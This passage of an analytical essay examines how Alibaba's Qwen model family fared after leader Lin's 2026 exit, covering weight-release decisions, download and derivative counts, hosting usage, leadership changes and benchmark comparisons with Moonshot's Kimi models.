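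Competition best explains what happened in August. Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3, a very large and capable model, in July. Once customers could download a strong Chinese model from a competitor, Alibaba had less to gain from keeping its own closed. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion called Qwen3.8-Max a supposed rival to Kimi K3 and thought the two licences were similar. MiniMax added to the pressure by opening a new video model, a different kind of product, on the day Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max.

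But the same competition did not lead Alibaba to open Qwen4-Max three months later. Alibaba may have judged the new model far enough ahead to sell, or it may open the model later. By 5 December, only 19 days had passed since the launch. Unlike in August, though, Alibaba launched the model with closed weights and no reported date for publishing them.

Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed but could not raise its prices. The model costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, both 25% less than Qwen3.8-Max. No other company could host Qwen4-Max, but customers could choose other companies' models, so Alibaba still had to compete on price.

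Safety is another possible reason to keep Qwen4-Max closed, because people who have a model's weights can train away its safeguards, but there is no direct evidence that this was Alibaba's reason. Stan reported that Alibaba had removed training data meant to improve the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and had added training against help with chemical and biological weapons, but did not connect these measures with the closed weights. DeepSeek, by contrast, set safety conditions in December for publishing the weights of its most capable model, according to a TechNode headline.

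The disappearance of the smallest models is the best evidence that losing Lin made a difference. An obvious explanation is that a team short of processors and senior staff concentrated on fewer sizes, and no one with Lin's influence insisted on the rest. Revenue pressure doesn't explain it well, since Alibaba loses few API sales when it publishes a model for phones, and competition would have been a reason to keep offering them. Alibaba may also have decided that the small Qwen3.5 models were good enough for the time being. If so, small Qwen4 models could still appear among the open releases the team says it is planning.

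## Whether developers kept using Qwen

Neither Lin's exit nor the narrower range of open models had driven developers away from Qwen by August 2026. They had downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face about 2 billion times since January, nearly five times as often as Google's, and were still publishing new derivatives at a steady rate. However, these measures would be slow to show a loss of confidence, because much of the traffic comes from automated systems and old models. Evidence that reacts faster is mixed: new open Qwen models were popular, but few developers used Qwen through OpenRouter, a service that connects them to many companies' models, and Qwen had been weak there before March too.

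### How the reports count

The most careful download count from just before the exits is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). The report covers about 1,500 open language models and excludes other kinds, such as image generators. It defines a download as any request to the server that holds a model's files, whether from a person or a program. For the years up to July 2025, Lambert and Brand used figures from Hugging Face and removed unusual spikes. After July 2025, they recorded the totals themselves every day.

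By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million downloads on this count, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama. In February alone it had 153.6 million, more than double the 71.2 million for eight other leading developers combined. The launch of Qwen3.5 that month probably raised the figure, but Qwen also led a similar group in December, by 87.5 million to 61.3 million.

Lambert and Brand identified derivatives using a label where developers name the model they started from. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded copies merely converted to run on a home computer. In February, 69% of the new derivatives that met these conditions came from Qwen models.

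Hugging Face counts derivatives more broadly. The total in *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 14 August, probably includes converted copies. According to The AI Wire's summary of that report, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), there were 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, and Qwen itself had published only 54 of them. Hugging Face's Spring report (2026) came out on 17 March, less than two weeks after the exits, so it mostly describes the period before them.

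| Source | What it counts | Figure for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM Report | Downloads of language models from Hugging Face since November 2023 | 942.1 million by March 2026 |
| ATOM Report | Share of new derivatives, without converted copies | 69% in February 2026 |
| Hugging Face, Spring | Derivatives on Hugging Face | More than 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, Spring | All models with a Qwen tag | More than 200,000 |
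| Hugging Face, Summer | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 | About 2.045 billion |
| Hugging Face, Summer | Derivatives on Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, August | Downloads | More than 3 billion |
| Alibaba, August | Derivatives | More than 300,000 |

### Before and after the exits

Qwen's models had 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with about 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article on the website of a Chinese trade promotion body. Qwen's total was more than three times the other two combined.

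Qwen's total averages roughly 290 million downloads a month over about seven months. That is almost double the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand recorded in February, but the difference doesn't show that use doubled after Lin left. Lambert and Brand counted a selected list of language models, while Hugging Face's total probably also includes Qwen's other models, such as those that help search engines compare texts. It also includes January and February, when Lin was still in charge.

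The figures for derivatives are more useful because Hugging Face gave a daily rate. Developers published roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, according to a passage from the Summer report that Constellation Research quoted. January to July has 212 days, so the total for the period is between

180 × 212 = 38,160 and 210 × 212 = 44,520

Developers therefore published more than a quarter of all Qwen derivatives in those seven months. If they published at a steady rate, about 27,000 to 31,000 of these derivatives appeared between 5 March and the end of July, after Lin announced his exit.

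The narrow range also limits how much the exits can have affected the rate. Even a fall from the top of the range before March to the bottom afterwards would be only 14%, much less than if developers had left Qwen in large numbers.

Hugging Face probably took the Spring count of derivatives around the start of the year, since subtracting seven months of growth from the Summer total of 151,448 leaves 107,000 to 113,000, close to the Spring total. Treating the difference of about 38,000 between the two totals as growth from 17 March to the end of July would overstate the rate at over 280 a day, above Hugging Face's own range.

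Qwen's share of new derivatives may have fallen even though its rate held steady, because the number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over the period of the Summer report. No later figure is comparable with the 69% for February. Still, Qwen had more derivatives in August than Google and Meta combined, as it had in the Spring report. Google had 82,506, and Meta had about 58,000, judging by Hugging Face's statement that Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta.

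### Alibaba's larger figures

Alibaba announced in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, but news outlets disagreed about how long this had taken. Rai (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the downloads had accumulated over the previous six months. The China Daily article called them cumulative and said they came from all platforms, including Alibaba's own ModelScope. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn also gave 3 billion as a total, without a time limit, in *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, attributed the six-month figure to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's own count was a third lower.

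Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads was almost certainly a cumulative total. In March, Reuters had reported a total of more than a billion. If users had downloaded Qwen another 3 billion times in six months, the total would have been about 4 billion, and Alibaba would surely have announced that instead. Adding Hugging Face's count of 2 billion downloads for 2026 to the earlier billion also gives about 3 billion. This match is approximate, because the March figure may include some downloads from January and February, and Hugging Face's count excludes downloads from ModelScope.

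Alibaba's and Hugging Face's download figures for Qwen can both be right, because Hugging Face counted one platform for part of one year, while Alibaba apparently counted every platform since Qwen's launch. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, presented the gap between the two figures as a discrepancy.

Alibaba's 300,000 derivatives are about twice Hugging Face's 151,448, and here the likely reason is a looser definition. In the spring, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives but over 200,000 models when it included everything with a Qwen tag. The broader count was about 1.77 times the narrower one. The same ratio in August would give

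151,448 × 1.77 ≈ 268,000

Derivatives on ModelScope could account for the rest. It is therefore more accurate to measure growth by comparing 113,000 with 151,448, or 200,000 with 300,000. Comparing the narrow spring count of 113,000 with Alibaba's August figure of 300,000 would make it seem that derivatives had nearly tripled.

### Why downloads react slowly

Suppose a software company tests its program with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. If its test system starts from an empty machine 50 times a day and downloads the model each time, it adds 1,500 downloads a month. A hospital that downloads a larger Qwen model once for 2,000 employees to use adds one download. The company's downloads could continue even if its engineers lost all faith in Qwen's future, because they might still have no reason to change the test.

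Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which search programs use to compare sentences, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is three-quarters of the figure for the whole Qwen family, yet only 5,156 people had ever marked it as liked.

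None of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022. A company that builds a product around a model usually keeps it for as long as it works, so today's downloads partly reflect decisions from years ago. For Qwen, many of those decisions date from Lin's time. Lambert and Brand found that six small models from the Qwen3 generation of April 2025 had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about a fifth of Qwen's total that month.

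Llama shows how long the delay can be. Its share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, after a disappointing reception for Llama 4. Its total downloads still rose over the next six months, from 323.7 million to 476.0 million, though part of that rise may come from looser filtering of the later data. In February 2026, 11% of new derivatives were still based on Llama, a year and a half after its share peaked at 44%.

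Qwen could follow the same course, and the Summer figures came too early to rule it out. Lambert predicted in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that American open models would slowly regain ground from early 2027, because China's momentum takes a long time to slow. His forecast covers all Chinese developers and has nothing to do with Lin, but he assumes a similar delay.

There is reason to expect some decline. According to The AI Wire's summary, Hugging Face attributed Qwen's popularity as a base for derivatives to frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen had become less attractive on all three counts since March. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, likewise argued that a family with many sizes is more likely to become a standard than one with only the largest models. Qwen has the most to lose in small models, as it had 44%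 of the tracked downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### How new models did after the exits

Downloads of a new model change sooner after news than a model family's total downloads do, because no one has built the new model into older products yet. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the small models released just before Lin's post, is especially useful because nearly all its downloads came after the news. Lambert and Brand gave its cumulative downloads at several points after its release, from which daily averages can be calculated.

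| Approximate period in 2026 | New downloads | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 March | 166,000 | 24,000 |
| 9 to 16 March | 585,000 | 84,000 |
| 16 March to 1 April | 1.6 million | 103,000 |
| 1 April to 1 May | 3.9 million | 130,000 |

Average daily downloads were still rising two months after the launch. Some were automated, as with any small model, but developers had to choose the model before their systems could download it, and the news about Lin evidently did not stop them from doing so.

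To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand introduced the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM = a model's downloads by a given age ÷ the tenth-highest total for models of similar size at the same age

A score above 1 means a model has passed that tenth-place cutoff. After 60 days, Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads and the cutoff for its size was about 1.5 million, so it scored about 4, down from almost 9 after two weeks. Scores often fall after a strong launch, though. DeepSeek OCR, another small model, dropped from about 15 to 6 between two weeks and 60 days after release.

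The largest open Qwen3.5 model, released on 16 February, scored 10.7 after 14 days, on 2 March, and 10.1 after 30 days, on 18 March. The exits came between those dates and had little visible effect on the score. By mid-May it was down to 5.9. That drop could be a delayed effect of the exits, but GLM-5, a large model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, fell more steeply between the same ages, from 20.2 to 7.4. MiniMax M2.1 dropped below 1, so the score does fall when developers abandon a model.

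These results concern models that the team finished under Lin, but interest in later ones was also strong. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, drew more than 13,000 likes in its first month and became the most-liked model on Hugging Face on 16 September, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face's Most-Liked Ranking* (2026). Likes measure attention rather than use, and only one model was in the top 25 for both likes and downloads in the Summer report. Still, the ranking suggests that developers had not lost interest in Qwen six months after the exits.

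Developers also built on the later models. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, a set of compressed versions for home computers, attracted about 3,670 likes and 125 discussion threads. Local Model Watch's *「Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Heavy-Deckard-Fine-Tune」VLMモデル* (2026) reported that a developer called DavidAU was still publishing new work based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2 December. The original model was by then more than seven months old, but Alibaba did not release an open successor of that size until two days later. This is one case of a developer staying with Qwen through a long wait, and it doesn't show how many others switched to a competitor's model.

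### Use through hosting services

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. Its users can usually switch models by changing a name in their code, so traffic can move within days. When MiniMax began charging for a previously free model in October, its weekly traffic fell by about 55%, according to *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

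Qwen was not among the leaders on OpenRouter in the autumn. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that the five most used models in the week of 5 to 11 October came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent. In the week of 16 to 22 November, six of the top nine models were Chinese, and those six processed 111.16 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

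The original Chinese report, by 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, gave separate figures for five of those six models, none of them from Qwen. In trillions of tokens, the sixth therefore processed

111.16 − (65 + 15.4 + 12.2 + 10.2 + 4.29) = 4.07

Even if the sixth was a Qwen model, it processed only about 2% of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens. Any Qwen model outside the top nine processed fewer. DeepSeek's most popular model processed about 16 times as many.

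This is not strong evidence that developers left Qwen, because Qwen had not been a leader on OpenRouter before March. Lambert and Brand reported that Chinese developers had 72.7% of the tokens among the leading open models in January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi 27.2%, which left at most 14.4% for Qwen and all other Chinese developers combined. Their data covered only the ten most used open models each month, so they may have undercounted Qwen, whose use was spread over many models. The November figures also include closed models, so they can't be compared precisely with the January ones.

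OpenRouter's rankings are a poor guide to how many developers use Qwen. Many Qwen users don't need OpenRouter because they run small models on their own machines, whereas few developers can run the very large models that are DeepSeek's strength. The rankings also leave out traffic through Alibaba's own API, other cloud services and private servers. They do suggest that Qwen's popularity as a free download had not made it a favourite among people who pay per token. That matters to Alibaba, which hoped free models would bring in paying customers.

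### Companies that stayed or left

No major company is known to have dropped Qwen because Lin left. That is weak evidence that none did, since companies seldom announce which models they have stopped using. Hugging Face noted that by early 2026 programming tools such as Cursor and VS Code supported both open and closed models. A customer could therefore move part of its work away from Qwen without outsiders noticing.

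Unsloth is the clearest example of a company that stayed with Qwen. It publishes compressed models and versions prepared for further training, and Hugging Face ranked it third as a source of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. Much of its work extends Qwen, and it continued with Qwen3.8. Hugging Face also kept promoting Qwen, and its staff published a post about the first open Qwen4 model, *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026), on the day the model was released. Both companies attract users by offering popular models, so their support is weak evidence of how much they trusted Alibaba's plans.

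Larger American developers were still using Chinese models. According to The AI Wire, most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 were built on Chinese ones. The summary doesn't separate Qwen from DeepSeek and the others, so it can't show whether developers left Qwen for another Chinese model.

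## Whether the team and its models held up

By November 2026 Qwen was in about the same position as before the exits, close behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Some people had feared when Lin left that Qwen's new models would fall behind, which would have given developers a good reason to leave. After the exits, Alibaba reorganised its AI work three times and did not present a permanent successor to Lin until September. Most of the models it released up to August probably drew on work begun under Lin, so they are weak evidence of how well the team does without him. Qwen4, launched in November, is better evidence, though still imperfect.

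### Who ran Qwen after Lin

Zhou Jingren took charge of Qwen temporarily in March. Citing LatePost, 杨 (2026) reported in *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* that Liu Dayiheng already ran pre-training and also looked after the coding models and post-training, Yu Bowen's old area. Eddie Wu then reorganised the structure above them in March, April and June. Most of the dates below come from 钛媒体's *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”*, a commentary on a Chinese technology site, and 杨's (2026) *传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职*.

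| Date in 2026 | Change | Who ran the Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Lin leaves | Zhou Jingren, temporarily |
| Mid-March | Wu forms Alibaba Token Hub, a business group that includes Tongyi Lab, the Qwen app and the API business | Zhou, under Wu |
| 8 April | Tongyi Lab becomes a business unit, and Wu heads a new technology committee for the whole company | Zhou, also chief AI architect |
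| 8 June | Wu merges the Tongyi unit with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which he directs himself | Wu, with Liu over the core model teams |
| 22 September | Liu appears in public as head of Qwen | Liu, within Token Foundry |

In April, Zhou handed his post as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud to Li Feifei, a database specialist. In June he became Alibaba's chief scientist and head of a new research institute, but no longer managed the Qwen teams. 钛媒体's critical column *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗* described these moves as demotions presented as promotions. Zhou's own hint in March that he had been marginalised fits that reading.

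Zhou, the executive said to be behind the open-source strategy, stayed at Alibaba but from June no longer ran the teams whose models the company might release openly. Two months later, Alibaba released the weights of a Max flagship model for the first time, so its willingness to publish weights evidently did not depend on Zhou running Qwen.

Reports that Zhou had applied to resign spread on 12 and 13 June, within a week of his appointment as chief scientist. Alibaba denied them on 14 June. The column in 钛媒体 took the two days of silence as a sign that the reports were partly true and that Zhou was still negotiating, but a simpler explanation for the slow reply is that 13 and 14 June were a weekend. The column also argued, plausibly, that Alibaba would want Zhou to stay because losing him days after his appointment would have alarmed investors and outside developers.

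Liu was unusually well prepared to succeed Lin. He had joined Alibaba in 2021 and led the development of the language models from the first Qwen to Qwen3.5, according to *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), a profile by the Chinese business outlet 字母榜. If that is right, much of the technical knowledge behind Qwen stayed when Lin left. Liu was also responsible for both main stages of training, which Lin had wanted to keep close together.

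But Liu's job was narrower than Lin's. He became head of language models in a unit that Wu directed, whereas Lin's team had also built image and speech models and started a robotics group. In June, 钛媒体 had argued that Alibaba no longer wanted one dominant leader for its AI work. Liu's appointment three months later partly contradicts this, but Wu kept the wider authority.

字母榜 contrasted Lin, who promoted Qwen on social media and posted job ads himself, with Liu, who had rarely appeared in public. It argued that Alibaba now needed steady delivery and coordination more than a spokesman. That may be true inside the company, but it is little help to outside developers who had relied on Lin.

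### Later rumours about the team

In November an online publisher claimed that Zhou Hao, the former Google DeepMind researcher who by then led Qwen's post-training, had left Alibaba. The Qwen team denied the story on 27 November and said it would sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). The team also pointed out that the article used the wrong Chinese character in Zhou Hao's name.

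A company has an interest in denying that its senior researchers are leaving, but this denial deserves more weight than a routine statement because it came with a public threat to sue, which would be embarrassing if Zhou Hao then turned out to have left. The two rumours are poor evidence that the team was breaking up. They show that the March exits had made further departures easy to believe, which could itself make recruitment harder.

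### What the leavers did next

On 12 August, Lin announced that he had founded a company in Shanghai called Pragmatik Labs. Company records list Lin as the legal representative of its main Chinese entity, Yuyong (Shanghai) Technology, which was registered on 13 May, according to China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026). The registration came less than ten weeks after his last day at Alibaba.

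The company plans to build agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using tools and reacting to the results. Some would do office work, and others would control physical machines. 智东西's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026) connected the plan to control machines with the robotics group that Lin had set up inside Qwen.

Developers who hoped that Lin would soon start another family of open models had little evidence that he would. At the launch, his company's website listed no models, demonstrations or release dates, according to 老编聊科技's *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (2026). The article also said that investors were backing both Lin and a team that had come out of Qwen. This suggests that Alibaba lost more people to Lin's company than the few who said goodbye in March, though the article did not say how many.

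Investors valued the start-up at about $2 billion in its first round. The venture capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG reportedly invested $100 million each and Tencent $20 million, and a fund backed by the Shanghai government also took part. In November the valuation rose to $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

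The $5 billion valuation of Lin's company doesn't measure what Alibaba lost. The new investors put in only tens of millions of dollars, and at that valuation $50 million would buy 1% of the company. So a few enthusiastic buyers of a small stake can set a very high price. The investors were also paying for what Lin might build next, which Alibaba might never have asked him to build.

Hui was already at Meta, but it is less clear where Yu Bowen and Kaixin Li went.

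### How Qwen compared with its competitors

Qwen did not have the best open model even before the exits. Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, combines several test results in its Intelligence Index. On 11 February, Z.ai's GLM-5 took first place among open models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026). The largest Qwen3.5 model came out five days later and scored 45, behind GLM-5 at 50 and Kimi K2.5 at 47.

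That was a good result for a model with little more than half as many parameters as GLM-5 and about 40% as many as Kimi K2.5. But Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) also recorded a serious weakness. When the model failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining to answer.

Another independent measure put Qwen level with the leader. The research group Epoch AI also combines many tests into one score, and its *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* gives the version on Alibaba's servers 147 points, the same as a Z.ai model released on 11 February, evidently GLM-5. In early March, then, Qwen was level with the best open model or slightly behind it.

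Artificial Analysis changes its tests, so scores from different versions of its index cannot be compared fairly. GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August but only 32 on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version with harder tests. Qwen4-Max's score of 43 in November therefore does not mean it was worse than Qwen3.5, which scored 45 in February. This table compares scores from the same version of the index.

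| Date in 2026 | Qwen model | Score | Kimi model | Score | Qwen's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 45 | Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 2 |
| Early August | Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | Kimi K3 | 60 | 2 |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | 43 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 3 |

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports the August scores, and TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the November comparison. The deficit barely changed over nine months, although a point may not represent the same difference in ability on each version of the index.

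Qwen's position rose and fell between these dates. At the end of April, the three leading open models came from Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Alibaba had released the weights of only two medium-sized models that month. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reported that Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max became the best Chinese model in May and ranked seventh in the world. Kimi K3 overtook it in July by 13 points, and Qwen3.8-Max then closed most of that gap.

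Qwen3.8-Max was the high point of the year. In early August it ranked fifth on the Intelligence Index and second among open models. It also ranked first on Artificial Analysis' separate Agentic Index, which measures how well models use tools to solve complex problems. It scored 55.4 there, compared with 50.1 for Kimi K3, according to 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单*.

By late September Qwen3.8-Max was still first on the Agentic Index but seventh on the Intelligence Index. 字母榜 treated the seventh place as a worrying sign for Liu. It looks less worrying given that Qwen3.7-Max had also been seventh in May. Other companies had released new models since early August, including GLM-5.3, whose score of 60 pushed Qwen3.8-Max down a place.

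The small models improved even more clearly. In August, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.8 27B a score of 52, the best among 135 open models of similar size. At about the same time, it scored the largest Qwen3.5 model at 34. Within six months, the team had produced a much better model with about a fifteenth as many parameters. For most developers, this mattered more than the flagship's rank because they could run the 27-billion-parameter model themselves.

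Qwen4-Max was a clear improvement on its predecessor but did not catch the leaders. It scored 43 on the new index, 9 points more than the 34 that Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* reports for a September update of Qwen3.8-Max. That update was also slow, averaging 43 minutes per task when comparable models typically took about 12. In late October at least seven models already scored higher than Qwen4-Max, with a top score of 58, so it entered the ranking in eighth place at best.

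### What users preferred

Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In the week of 3 to 9 August, Qwen3.8-Max ranked 6th for text with a rating of 1497, and Kimi K3 ranked 14th with 1485, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). IT之家 reported that by 16 to 22 November, Qwen3.8-Max had dropped to 26th with 1484, below Kimi K3, which was 22nd with 1488.

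A fall of 20 places sounds dramatic, but the ratings were very close together. Arena uses the Elo system from chess, in which the expected share of votes for model A against model B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

In August, Qwen3.8-Max led Kimi K3 by 12 points, so it should have won about 51.7% of their contests. In November, Kimi K3 led by 4 points and should have won about 50.6%. Hardly any user would notice either difference. Even November's top model, rated 1527, should have beaten Qwen3.8-Max only about 56% of the time.

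Qwen4-Max entered Arena's agent leaderboard at 18th in November. Some headlines mentioned this alongside Google's new Gemini 4 Neon placing third, but Gemini's rank was on the text leaderboard. IT之家 warned readers not to compare ranks across the leaderboards.

### Did the organisation outlast its leader?

This record may mean that Qwen no longer needed Lin. The person who had led its language models stayed, and Qwen kept releasing models. The unnamed investor who expected a delay of six months to a year was wrong about the next full generation. Qwen4-Max came out nine months after Qwen3.5, which had come out about ten months after Qwen3.

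The team may also depend less on individual researchers than it used to. Liu said in September that Qwen3.8-Max had spent more than a month improving its own training with almost no human involvement. It had built training data, designed experiments and found faults, and its score on Artificial Analysis' tests had risen from 40 to 45. Liu said this work was still at an early stage. If it continues, losing a few senior people will do less damage than it would have in 2024.

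The other reading is that Alibaba was still drawing on work done before March. A large model takes months to design, train and test, so a team can lose important people and still release good models for some time. How far the later models can be used to judge the effect of the exits depends on when work on them began.

| Model | Time since Lin's exit | How much of the work was probably done before it |
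|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6 | 4 to 7 weeks | Most |
| Qwen3.7-Max | About 2 to 3 months | A large part |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5 months | The basic design and much of the method |
| Qwen4-Max | 8 months | Perhaps some early design experiments |

The estimates for the first two rows are based only on timing. The evidence for Qwen3.8-Max is better because Alibaba says it built the model from Qwen3.5, and the two have very similar designs. Lin's team as it was before March therefore contributed to the model's success in August, though the additional agentic training may have come later.

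Qwen4, which uses a new design, was already in training when Liu spoke on 22 September, so most of the final work took place under Wu and Liu. But Lin had said that the experiments behind Qwen3-Next took about a year. If those for the Qwen4 design, which Alibaba previewed in August 2026, took as long, they began while Lin was still in charge.

The 2027 models should be better evidence of whether the team held up. Liu plans for Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 to have 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, at least twice as many as Qwen4-Max. A failed training run at that size would be extremely expensive, so a team that could no longer choose good designs or train reliably would have trouble hiding it.

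So far the steady results favour the first reading, but they cannot rule out a moderate loss. If Qwen4-Max would have scored 48 under Lin, enough to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the exits lowered its score by 5 points and lost Qwen the lead among Chinese models, yet the published scores would be the same. It is equally possible that Lin would have spent the year in disputes with management and the model would have scored 40.

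Comparing Qwen with Kimi helps a little, because both benefited from general progress in AI but only Qwen lost Lin. Qwen's deficit grew by only 1 point between February and November, but it was 13 points for a few weeks in the summer because Moonshot released its new Kimi model first. Launch timing can move the gap that much, so a change of a few points is too small to attribute to one person's departure.

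The effect of the exits is even harder to isolate because Alibaba responded to them with Wu's task force. If the resignations alarmed management into giving Qwen more processors, the exits may have helped later models as well as harmed them.
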